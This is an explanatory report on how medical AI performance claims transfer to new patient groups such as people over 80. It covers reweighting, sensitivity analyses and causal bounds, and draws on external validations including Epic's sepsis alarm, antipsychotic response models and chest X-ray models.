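Tests of AI on medical data can include details about the patients, since medical images come from real people and hospitals store information about them. *BenchX* (2026), a test of cancer detection on CT scans, records age, sex and scanning protocol for many of its scans, and race for some, but two older collections of pancreas scans in it offer little beyond sex and tumor size. Text can come with such records as well. *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* (2026) reports age, sex, ethnicity, language and insurance for the patients behind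 589 clinical notes.

### Weighting on the text itself

Since both populations write messages, the company might compute the weights from the text instead of choosing covariates. A language model can turn each message into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Messages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The company would train a classifier to distinguish source messages from target messages by their embeddings, and use its probabilities as p(X).

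The weights are technically easy to estimate with a classifier that predicts which population a case belongs to. Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that estimating the two populations' densities directly is hard when there are many covariates, while estimating a probability of membership is a standard task with many good methods. But the weights become unreliable if the classifier separates the populations too well. If nurses wrote the source messages and patients typed the target ones, the classifier will learn to recognize nurses' writing. Suppose 995 of the 1,000 source cases look so unlike the target messages that they get a weight of 0.01, while the other five resemble them and get a weight of 49. The effective sample size is then about 5.

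The classifier also can't separate the differences that matter from those that don't. It will respond to a greeting or a template heading, which reduces precision without removing any bias, and it can't respond to an age that nobody mentioned. It is also much harder for a geriatrician to dispute 1,000 unnamed numbers than the claim that only the number of illnesses matters. Embeddings therefore look like a poor substitute for recorded covariates, though they could be a useful check on them. After weighting on age and illness, the company could test whether a classifier can still tell the two sets of messages apart, and have somebody read the messages it separates most easily.

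### When only summary statistics are available

Sometimes the company can't get individual records for the target population. A nursing-home chain may be unwilling to share them but willing to report that 70% of its residents have several long-term illnesses. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) shows how to work from such figures. The method finds weights that make the source cases match the reported statistics. Many sets of weights usually do, so it picks the set closest to equal weights. Each case's weight is then proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features.

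In simulations with 5,000 people and ten features, a model had an AUC of about 0.85 in the source population and 0.73 in the target population. The method's estimate of the target AUC was off by 0.011 on average when the features were correlated similarly in both populations, and by 0.043 when the correlations differed strongly. El-Hay and Yanover also tested the method on real patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. They trained models on English patients aged 64 or under and estimated the AUC for patients over 64. Serious complications occurred within three years in 8% of the younger group and 31% of the older group. The estimates were close to the real values, both in this test and when the younger patients were the target.

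The results were more mixed for stroke. El-Hay and Yanover weighted British records to match the published statistics of other databases, then compared their estimates with AUCs that another team had already measured in those databases. For one risk score, the estimate's confidence interval included the measured AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the interval missed the measured AUC, but the estimate was closer to it than the unweighted British figure was.

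The triage company would be in a weaker position than these tests suggest. In the simulations, the published statistics included the mean and variance of each feature separately for people with and without the outcome. Studies of a disease often report such figures. But nobody has published them for the over-80s who message this service, divided by a panel of doctors into those who needed an ambulance and those who could have stayed at home. With statistics on covariates alone, the company would again have to assume conditional exchangeability.

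The method can detect some failures of overlap. If 5% of the residents are on dialysis and none of the tested patients are, no weights can reproduce the 5%. Other problems are harder to notice, because published tables usually describe one feature at a time. Suppose the adviser is wrong 25% of the time for patients who both have several illnesses and live alone, and 5% of the time for everyone else. A survey reports that 70% of people over 80 in the area have several illnesses and 50% live alone. The share with both features could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, so the adviser's error rate could be between 9% and 15%. To narrow that range, the company could ask the people who ran the survey what share of respondents had both features.

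## What if the group differs in ways nobody measured?

The reweighted estimate of 12% adjusts for only one difference between the tested patients and the over-80s, which is how many long-term illnesses they have. The over-80s may also be harder to advise for reasons the company never recorded, such as taking a medicine that hides a fever.

The company can't test conditional exchangeability with the data it used for weighting. The 500 target records list illnesses but not the right advice, so they are consistent with any error rate among those people.

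### Why unlabelled cases cannot settle it

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that cleverer methods can't avoid this problem. It considers a program that receives labelled cases from a source population and unlabelled cases from a target population, and must then classify the target cases. The paper constructs two possible targets that look identical in all the data the program receives, although every right answer in one is wrong in the other. Any program's error rates on the two targets therefore add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

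Assuming covariate shift, meaning that cases with the same covariates have the same label in both populations, does not ensure that results from the source hold in the target. In one example, each case is a point on a line. The source cases sit at odd multiples of a tiny step and all have the label 0, while the target cases sit at even multiples and all have the label 1. The assumption holds trivially because no point occurs in both populations, yet a model that always predicts 0 is right on every source case and wrong on every target case. The same problem arises with text because two patients almost never write the same message. If a company treats the whole message as the covariate, its data will almost never contradict exchangeability, but it also has to assume that the adviser does equally well on similar messages.

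Nobody expects every right answer to flip at age 80. The proof shows only that the data can't rule out such changes, so medical knowledge is needed to do it.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a result closer to the company's problem of estimating the error of a model it already has. With no restrictions on the model, its accuracy in the target group can be worked out only when the assumptions and data together determine how the right answers depend on the inputs there. They give the example of two common assumptions that fit the same data but imply different error rates.

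Suppose a crude triage adviser sends people to the emergency department exactly when their message mentions confusion. Of 1,000 tested patients, 100 need the emergency department. Confusion is mentioned by 80 of those 100 and by 90 of the other 900, so the adviser misses 20 patients and sends 90 unnecessarily, an error rate of 11%. Among people over 80, 45% of messages mention confusion, and nobody has labelled any of this group's messages to show whether the person needed the emergency department.

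Confusion may be more common in old age but mean the same as before, so that 80 in every 170 people who mention it need the emergency department. This is covariate shift, and the adviser's error rate would then be 25%. Or serious illness may be more common, with 80% of seriously ill people and 10% of the others still mentioning confusion. This is label shift. Half of the over-80s would then need the emergency department, and the error rate would be 15%. Collecting more unlabelled messages can't show which explanation is right, so doctors would need to review some. Among 30 messages that mention confusion, they should find about 14 emergencies under covariate shift and about 27 under label shift.

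Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method that uses the model's confidence. The company would find the confidence level below which 7% of the tested cases fall, to match the adviser's 7% error rate. If 11% of the over-80s' messages fall below that level, the estimated error rate for them is 11%. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must still fail for some kinds of shift. If the model mistakes pneumonia in an old person for ordinary tiredness, it may do so with high confidence. A rise in low-confidence messages is a good reason to collect labels, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that the model works for the group.

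### Assuming a difference of a chosen size

The company can instead ask how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change its conclusion. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for prediction models in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*. They use an exponential tilt, which statisticians had already applied to missing data and, in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022), to trial results:

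f(y | x, S = 0) ∝ e^(η q(y)) × f(y | x, S = 1)

Here f(y | x, S = 0) is the distribution of outcomes among target patients with covariates x, and the f on the right is the corresponding distribution for source patients. The function q increases with the outcome and is often the outcome itself. The analyst chooses η, where 0 means conditional exchangeability holds and values further from 0 mean larger violations.

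For a yes-or-no outcome, the tilt multiplies the odds by e^η. If a fraction g of source patients with certain covariates have the outcome, the fraction in the target is e^η g / (e^η g + 1 − g). If g is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, and doubling them gives 1 to 2, or 33%. If a model predicts a 20% chance of the outcome for these patients, its squared error is 0.64 for those who have the outcome and 0.04 for the rest, so doubling the odds raises the expected error from 0.16 to 0.24. Averaging these expected errors over the target patients gives the model's risk for that η.

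Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh applied the method to the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which began in 1975. Some of its heart patients joined a randomized trial, while others declined but agreed to be followed. The source was 430 patients who had surgery outside the trial. The researchers used half of them to fit a model predicting death within ten years and the other half to test it. The target was the patients who had surgery in the trial, with their deaths treated as unknown.

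Among patients outside the trial, 18.6% died within ten years. The researchers supposed that the death rate in the target population might be anywhere from half to double that, or 9.3% to 37.2%. This corresponds to η between −0.95 and 1.25, which multiplies the odds of death by 0.39 to 3.5. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Much of that range comes from the death rate itself, since forecasting 18.6% for everybody would score about 0.09 at the lowest death rate and 0.27 at the highest.

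If the outcome's rate in the target group is known, for example from a disease registry, the company can solve for the η that reproduces it, which can make the analysis much more precise. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* does the same for sensitivity. Even then, the method assumes that one η fits every kind of patient.

### The tipping point for the triage adviser

For the triage adviser, the simplest version multiplies the odds that the advice was wrong. It starts from the tested error rates, which are 5% for patients with at most one illness and 15% for patients with several. Patients with several illnesses make up 70% of the over-80s.

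| Odds of error multiplied by | At most one illness | Several illnesses | All patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| 1.3 | 6.4% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 20.9% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 26.1% | 21.1% |

The adviser's estimated error rate exceeds the company's own 10% limit even with a factor of 1, which assumes that unmeasured differences have no effect. To bring the estimate down to 10%, the company would have to argue that unmeasured differences make the odds of error about a fifth lower for old people than for younger patients with as many illnesses.

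If a nursing-home chain decided before the test that it could accept an error rate of up to 15%, however, the claim would fail once unmeasured differences raised the odds of error by about 30%. This tipping point is useful because people can debate a specific number more easily than a vague worry.

It also ignores sampling error. The margin of error around the 12% was 3.5 points, so the upper limit is already above 15% even with no unmeasured difference. If the company had tested 10,000 people with the same mix of illnesses, the margin would be about 1.1 points, and the upper limit would reach 15% at a factor of just under 1.2. A buyer should ask for the tipping point of the upper limit.

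Multiplying the odds of error is a shortcut. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh instead tilt the outcome, which for the adviser would be the right level of urgency, and then calculate the loss. This can change the result. For example, if the adviser's usual mistake is to send people to the emergency department unnecessarily, a group with more real emergencies might see fewer errors. The shortcut also means that the company can't set the factor from hospital admission rates, which measure how many people needed urgent care but not how many the adviser got wrong.

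A single factor also moves every group in the same direction. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) notes that each value of a tilt gives one answer, whereas other sensitivity models give a range. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a model that gives a range, written for trials. It limits how far the probability of each outcome can differ between populations and finds the worst case. If the adviser's chances of being right and of being wrong could each change by a factor of up to 1.3 in either direction, the error rate for the over-80s would lie between 9.2% and 15.6%.

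### Which factor is plausible?

The differences the company did measure are a natural starting point for choosing the factor. Patients with several illnesses had 3.4 times the odds of error of the others. Using 3.4 would be too pessimistic, because it would mean that every person over 80, and none of the patients tested, has some unmeasured feature that raises the odds of error as much as having several illnesses does.

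A milder assumption is that such a feature affects 10% of the tested patients and 40% of the over-80s, regardless of how many illnesses they have. This gives a factor of about 1.5 and an error rate of 17%. If the feature affects only 25% of the over-80s, the error rate is 14.5%. The claim that the error rate is at most 15% fails when the share of over-80s affected passes about 28%. A geriatrician may well be able to judge whether 28% of these patients are too confused to describe their symptoms, even without an opinion about η.

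The company can also redo its estimate as if it had never recorded illness. The estimate would then be 7% instead of 12%, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.8. Since leaving out one recorded covariate changes the odds that much, the company would need a good argument that everything it left out would change them by a factor of less than 1.3.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), about consumer surveys answered by language models, proposes using the measured covariate shift to judge how large a hidden shift could plausibly be. It cites a finding by Jin and colleagues (2025) that conditional shift is typically no larger than covariate shift. Illness moved the adviser's estimate by 5 points, so a rough use of this rule would allow another 5 points either way, giving a range of 7% to 17%. But the rule probably won't hold for a group singled out because its illnesses present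 differently.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, treat text directly. They distinguish facts that are missing from the text, such as who wrote it, from facts that a human reader could find in the text but that the model's numerical representation loses. Adjusting on embeddings misses both. They bound the resulting bias in the estimated loss by

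ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Two of the terms come from the data. σ is the typical error when predicting the loss from the recorded features, and ν is the root mean square of the weights. The other three terms describe the unmeasured variables. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that they would explain, C_D² is the proportion by which they would raise the mean squared weight, and ρ is how strongly these two effects are correlated.

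For the adviser, σ is about 0.25 and ν about 1.6. In the worst case, when ρ is 1, missing variables that explain 7.5% of the remaining variation and raise the mean squared weight by 7.5% could add three points, raising 12% to 15%. As with the tilt, the analyst has to choose these values, though Lin and colleagues suggest basing them on what the recorded variables contribute.

### Bounds from a causal diagram

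A company that knows something about why the groups differ can do better than a general limit on the difference. It can record this knowledge in a selection diagram, where squares mark the variables that may work differently in the target group. The unmarked variables may limit the error rate in that group even if they don't determine it. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a method for finding this limit, which is the highest target error among all the causal models that fit both the diagram and the source data.

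In the pneumonia example, suppose the adviser is wrong on 8% of messages that describe cough and fever and on 50% of those that mention only confusion and tiredness. The company is confident that these rates hold at any age but doesn't know what share of people over 80 write the vaguer kind of message. It can then conclude only that the error rate for this group is at most 50%. If geriatricians are sure that no more than 40% write such messages, the limit falls to 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 25%. If records from a similar group of old people show that the share is 30%, the company can estimate the error rate at about 21%.

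The problem is harder when something unrecorded affects both the feature a model uses and the answer it predicts. In one such example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier predicts a yes-or-no answer from a yes-or-no feature. One source population matches the target population in how the answer arises, and another matches it in how the feature arises. The classifier is wrong 11% of the time in one source and 6% in the other, but it could be wrong up to 18% of the time in a target population consistent with everything known. More data from the two sources would not lower that figure.

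Another example compares classifiers that score well in two sources. One had errors of 1% and 4%, but it relied on a feature whose link to the answer can change, and its error could reach 90% in the worst compatible target. Another had errors of 3% and 5% and a worst-case error of about 5%, so a buyer who looked only at source scores would have picked the wrong classifier.

They also simulated a hospital that has no data of its own and wants to predict Alzheimer's disease. The factors that determine blood pressure work differently there, and in the worst case the models that used blood pressure did no better than chance. A model that used only a symptom of the disease performed better, because the diagram assumed that the disease produces the symptom in the same way everywhere. For patients over 80, that assumption is often in doubt. The bounds hold only if the diagram is right, and the tests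 used simulated data and altered images of handwritten digits, not data from real patients.

### Who carries the weight?

Unmeasured differences can distort the estimate most when a few tested patients stand in for many target patients. When the triage test includes only 20 patients with several illnesses, those 20 carry 70% of the total weight. The term ν in Lin and colleagues' formula rises from 1.6 to about 5, and missing variables of the same strength could shift the estimate by 8 points instead of 3. The company should therefore report its largest weights, its effective sample size and a description of the patients who carry the most weight.

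*Who Are We Missing?* (Parikh, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual checks for poor overlap. Researchers often compare the average of each covariate in the two populations, but this can miss a rare combination, such as dementia in someone who lives alone. They also compare people's estimated probabilities of being in the source, which takes in all the covariates at once but doesn't give a plain description of who is missing. Neither check separates features that affect the result from those that don't.

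A method called ROOT searches for small decision trees that pick out the patients who make an estimate least precise. Its developers applied it to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, methadone and buprenorphine. Methadone lowered the chance of relapse within 24 weeks by 10.0 percentage points compared with buprenorphine. Weighting the result to match patients in publicly funded American programs gave a reduction of 9.7 points, with a standard error of 4.68. ROOT flagged two poorly represented groups: Black people who had used amphetamines but not cannabis, and Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative).

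Leaving these groups out kept 99% of the target population and changed the estimate to 12.2 points, but the standard error barely changed, to 4.67. The main benefit is therefore the description of these groups, which researchers could use to decide whom to recruit next. Another approach considered one combination of features at a time when choosing which patients to drop. It removed 11% of the population and gave an estimate of 27.7 points. Researchers who drop patients this way have to state whom the new estimate covers, because it can be very different from the old one.

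These checks can detect a shortage of patients with some recorded feature, but not a difference in features that nobody recorded. If the source excluded an entire group, as the advice line might exclude pregnant callers, Parikh and colleagues advise using the admission rules to remove that group from the target population before the analysis.

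## How well have performance claims held up in new patients?

A sensitivity analysis can show the triage company how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to undo its claim, but not how large such differences usually are. Tests of medical models on patients from other hospitals, countries and age groups give some idea of this. In some of these tests the model did almost as well as before, and in others it did little better than chance.

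### Epic's sepsis alarm and its other tools

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes software for patient records, released a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The alarm went off in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

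Part of the gap comes from how Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, while the Michigan team also looked for clinical signs. The triage company could have the same problem. If a hospital's geriatricians think that any 85-year-old on blood thinners who falls needs to go to the emergency department, and the company's panel of doctors disagrees, the adviser's measured error rate would be higher at that hospital even if the patients and the advice were identical.

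The result at Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 published tests of Epic's tools. The table compares Epic's own AUCs with the averages from outside tests for the five tools that had more than one.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Average AUC in outside tests | Lowest and highest outside AUC |
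|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (End-of-Life Care Index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration tool's average held up, but the last column would matter more to a buyer interested in a particular group. The tool's lowest AUC was 0.63, among 500 patients with COVID-19. The readmission tool scored 0.76 at one North Carolina hospital and 0.51, about the same as chance, among 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside hospital.

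The end-of-life tool had an AUC of 0.82 in 215,731 adults aged 65 or over, 0.73 in patients with metastatic cancer, and 0.71 in cancer patients admitted to hospital. It is easier to rank a healthy 66-year-old below a dying one than to rank two people who both have advanced cancer. The AUC can therefore be lower in a group whose members are all seriously ill, even if the tool's risk estimates are as accurate for them as for everyone else.

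A pooled average can also make a model's performance seem more certain to a buyer than it is. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports tests of COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries. The best model for deaths in hospital had an average AUC of 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.89. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new setting, was 0.59 to 0.95. Adding more settings narrows the confidence interval, but the prediction interval stays wide if the settings really differ. The prediction interval is therefore more relevant to a hospital in a country where nobody has tested the model.

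Epic released a second version of the sepsis alarm in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

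This is an improvement, but each health system first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the results don't show that it works in a new place without tuning. Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to sound the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false.

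AUC also depended on how predictions were counted. At Michigan, the new version's AUC was 0.82 when each hospital visit counted once and 0.72 when each score, calculated every 15 minutes, counted separately. The AUC was highest at the two systems where the typical visit lasted about five hours, perhaps because many of their patients were obviously not septic.

### Predicting who responds to an antipsychotic

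Epic's figures and the outside ones came from different teams, so it is hard to tell whether they differ because of the patients or the method. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem because one team ran every test. The team used five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients in all, and tried to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. One trial enrolled older adults, one teenagers, and one adults in their first episode of illness.

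The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance. Models tested on the same patients they were fitted to averaged 0.72. When the researchers repeatedly held back a tenth of a trial's patients for testing, the average fell to 0.60. Models applied to a different trial averaged 0.54, and they beat chance in only 3 of the 20 pairs of trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

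Two-thirds of the fall happened within a single trial, where the score dropped from 0.72 to 0.60, so a change of population can't explain that part. The models had learned accidental patterns in the patients they were fitted to. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) argue in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* that this also explains the poor results in other trials, because the models used 217 features and had too few patients to learn from. The trial of older adults supplied only 99 patients. Using only 33 features and 4,634 patients from 18 trials, they reached 0.64, and 0.67 in further trials that compared one active drug with another.

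*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports a similar success. Researchers trained one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. The models' balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62% to 69% in the group each was trained on and 63.5% to 65.7% in the other group. So the failure in the five trials probably had more to do with those models than with schizophrenia.

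Chekroud and colleagues raise another possible problem, which smaller models would not fix. Trials differ in how they recruit and treat patients, but these arrangements are the same for everyone within a trial, so a model built on one trial can't learn what difference they make. Similarly, the triage company's 1,000 cases all come from one advice line, so they can't be used to measure the effect of features of that service, such as how its nurses question callers.

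### Models that kept most of their performance

Some models have performed nearly as well in new populations without any adjustment. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which is built like a language model but takes a person's past diagnoses as input instead of words. It was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants and predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. When it was applied unchanged to 1.93 million people in Danish registries, its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on later UK Biobank data.

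To match the British participants, the researchers included only Danes aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016 and removed disease codes that UK Biobank lacked. The Danish records had no information on smoking, alcohol or weight, which makes the small drop in performance more impressive. But the test only shows how the model performs in another country among people of roughly the same age. Shmatko and colleagues say that Delphi-2M does not reliably model the years after 80, because UK Biobank has little follow-up for people that old. A company could therefore truthfully say that the model was validated in nearly two million new people and still have no good evidence that it works in a nursing home.

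*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction models that AI agents had built. Each agent received labelled patient data and had 12 hours to write code and train a model. Five of the 15 tasks tested the models on patients from another hospital, cohort or period. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores so that an uninformative prediction gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, then compared each of these five scores with the score on a matching task without such a change in patients.

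In three of the five tasks, the models kept between 85% and 103% of their original score. These tasks tested them on breast cancer patients from a separate trial, breast cancer patients diagnosed in later years, and intensive care patients in new hospitals. In the other two tasks, which predicted sepsis at a new hospital, they kept between 34% and 67%, though the 34% comes from a single run. Two coding agents, Codex and Autoresearch, kept about as much as simple models with fixed settings did, so more elaborate modeling didn't protect against the change in patients.

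The intensive care comparison is especially informative because both versions used the same test patients and differed only in whether the training data included other patients from the same hospitals. For Codex, the AUC was 0.877 with those other patients and 0.875 without them. The training data came from many American hospitals in one database, so the new hospitals may have differed little from the ones used in training.

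The sepsis models were trained at one hospital and tested at another, which is a much harder test of whether performance carries over. The drop in performance is also harder to interpret, because the score without the shift between hospitals came from patients at both, while the score with the shift came only from patients at the second. Some of the drop could therefore reflect patients at the second hospital whose sepsis is harder for any model to predict.

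Adding 500 labelled patients from the second hospital to the training data raised Codex's score on the same test patients from 0.231 to 0.299. Its score without the shift was 0.446, so the added data closed about a third of the gap.

### Groups inside a good average

A model can keep its overall score in a new hospital and still do worse for some patients. In every valid run of Zhou and colleagues' four tasks on deaths in intensive care, models ranked patients by risk less accurately in the oldest third than in any other age group. The average AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084, and it was nearly the same for the simple models.

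A shortage of old patients is an unlikely cause, since they made up a third of the test patients and probably a similar share of the training data. Their deaths may be harder to predict from the recorded features. But old age doesn't always make prediction harder. In a task that predicted deaths among participants in a national health survey, the youngest third usually had the lowest score. The agents checked performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid runs.

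Broadly trained image models show the same pattern. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which learned from chest X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 test images, its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings, and it did as well as or better than radiologists. But the share of sick patients it missed varied more by sex, age and race than the share that radiologists missed.

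The triage company might be surprised that, in the largest dataset, from Boston, CheXzero wrongly called sick patients healthy more often if they were aged 18 to 40 than if they were over 80. Among women, the difference was about 20 percentage points. The model tended to call healthy people sick more often in groups where it missed illness less often. One possible reason is that old people's X-rays look more abnormal in general, so a single threshold catches more of their illnesses and raises more false alarms. Whether the model works better for the old or the young then depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted.

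Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings in Spanish X-rays, choosing only findings on which the model had an AUC of at least 0.7. For 45 of them, the share of cases the model missed differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of these gaps are based on few images. The largest, 100 percentage points for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, is based on 163 images.

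A product can also fail to help a group even if it makes no more errors on that group than on others. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review trials of software that points out possible polyps to doctors during a colonoscopy. In a trial at 12 English hospitals, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 56.6% of patients with the software and 48.4% without it. Another trial enrolled people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Doctors in that trial found an average of 0.64 adenomas per patient both with and without the software.

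Baydili and colleagues suggest that doctors may already examine patients with Lynch syndrome so carefully that the software has little to add. The software may spot polyps just as well in these patients as in anyone else. If so, its claimed accuracy would hold for this group even though its claimed benefit would not. No one could have predicted this from the software's error rates alone, because the benefit depends on what the doctors would have found without it.

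### Language models in other languages

Developers of general language models can test a shift in language without finding any patients, by translating documents. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents from English into eight languages and back again. A program then scored how similar in meaning the results were to the originals, with 1 as the top score. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950, compared with 0.954 for Spanish, although Haitian Creole and Tagalog each make up less than 0.1% of a large collection of web text.

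This is encouraging, since an earlier study had found that ChatGPT made significantly more serious errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish. The type of document mattered much more than the language, with material on cancer scoring 0.984 and vaccine leaflets 0.919. But similarity to professional translations averaged 0.879 for widely used languages and 0.837 for the two rare ones. Anyaegbuna and colleagues think translators in the rarer languages have fewer settled conventions, so the models may phrase things differently without getting them wrong. Automatic scores can't show whether a patient would misunderstand a translation.

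The triage adviser would also need to understand messages that patients write, which is a different task from translating a leaflet out of English. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a closer task in *MIRA*. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, varying the formality and the amount of medical vocabulary. With three prompt formats and three ways of framing the question, this made 4,320 prompts. The effect of language differed among the five models, with no general disadvantage for Chinese. However, all five gave less complete answers when the wording suggested that the user knew little about health, although two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

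Chinese has an enormous amount of online text, so we can infer little about Somali from this result. The finding about wording could matter more for the adviser. If frightened relatives describe old people more vaguely than the nurses who wrote the test cases did, the adviser may give them less useful answers even in English.

### Which kind of shift explains a drop?

A model may score lower in a new place because the mix of patients is different or because patients with similar records have different outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method for dividing a drop between these causes. The method compares the original and new populations using a shared mix of patients. It weights each kind of patient in proportion to pq/(p + q), where p is that kind's share of the original population and q is its share of the new one, so kinds that are rare in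 either population count for little.

In the reweighting example, the triage adviser was wrong on 5% of source patients with at most one illness and 15% of those with several. Patients with several illnesses made up 20% of the source and 70% of the target, and they make up about 42% of the shared mix. Suppose doctors label cases from people over 80 and find error rates of 8% for those with at most one illness and 20% for those with several.

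| Mix of patients | Error rates used | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 7.0% |
| Shared | Source | 9.2% |
| Shared | Target | 13.0% |
| Target | Target | 16.4% |

The error rate rises by 9.4 points. Of these, 2.2 come from a larger share of the difficult patients already present in the source. Another 3.8 come from conditional shift, where error rates change but the mix of patients doesn't. The remaining 3.4 come from patients who are common in the target but uncommon in the source.

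The sizes of the three parts suggest what to do next. If the first part is large, the adviser needs to improve on a kind of patient the company already has cases of. If the middle part is largest, more cases from younger people won't help, and the company has to find out what changed. If the last part is large, the company should collect more cases of a kind it lacks. But the calculation requires error rates from the target group, so it can explain a drop only after somebody has tested the model in that group.

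The reweighted estimate of 12% accounts for 5 of the 9.4 points. The other 4.4 are the conditional shift averaged over the target's patients.

Jin and colleagues found that conditional shift is typically no larger than covariate shift, which would be reassuring if it held for medical models. The published cases can't show whether it does, because comparing AUCs from different hospitals mixes all three parts together. Some differences between hospitals, such as a new definition of sepsis, can also be large even when the patients' recorded features barely differ.

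### When reweighting would have predicted the result

Reweighting would probably have shown much of the end-of-life tool's drop in performance if Epic's three test sites treated enough people with metastatic cancer. Epic could have given those patients more weight when computing the AUC, and its own data would already have reflected how hard it is to rank very ill people against each other.

The same goes for the age gaps in intensive care and in chest X-rays, where the datasets include labelled data from old patients. Overlap still limits which dataset a company could use. Images of people aged 80 and over made up 15% of the Boston dataset (53,935 of 357,167) but only 0.9% of one from the US National Institutes of Health (1,019 of 112,120).

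Weighting would have failed for the first sepsis alarm if the definition of sepsis caused most of the gap. Epic's source cases were labeled from billing codes, so weighting them to look like Michigan's patients would have estimated how well the alarm predicted Michigan's billing codes. For the antipsychotic models, weighting the patients a model was fitted to would have started from the inflated 0.72. Weighting held-back patients would have started from the more realistic 0.60, but no weights could have adjusted for conditions that were the same for everyone in a trial.

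For predicting intensive care deaths in new hospitals, the unweighted score was almost exactly right, so reweighting would have done little except widen the margin of error.

So reweighting seems most trustworthy when only the mix of patients changes, and the same people define the right answer and collect the records in the same way. The triage company could check these conditions before calculating anything. If nurses wrote the test messages and patients will write the real ones, or if a different panel will judge the advice, its situation is more like the sepsis alarm's than the end-of-life tool's.

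None of these tests had real patients from a defined group use a general chat model. Epic's tools, the antipsychotic models and Delphi-2M work from structured records, and CheXzero reads images. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used documents. Xu and colleagues mostly used questions they had written themselves, and as a check they added 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese site Xiaohongshu, chosen by topic rather than by type of patient. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, real people talked to the models but acted out written scenarios.

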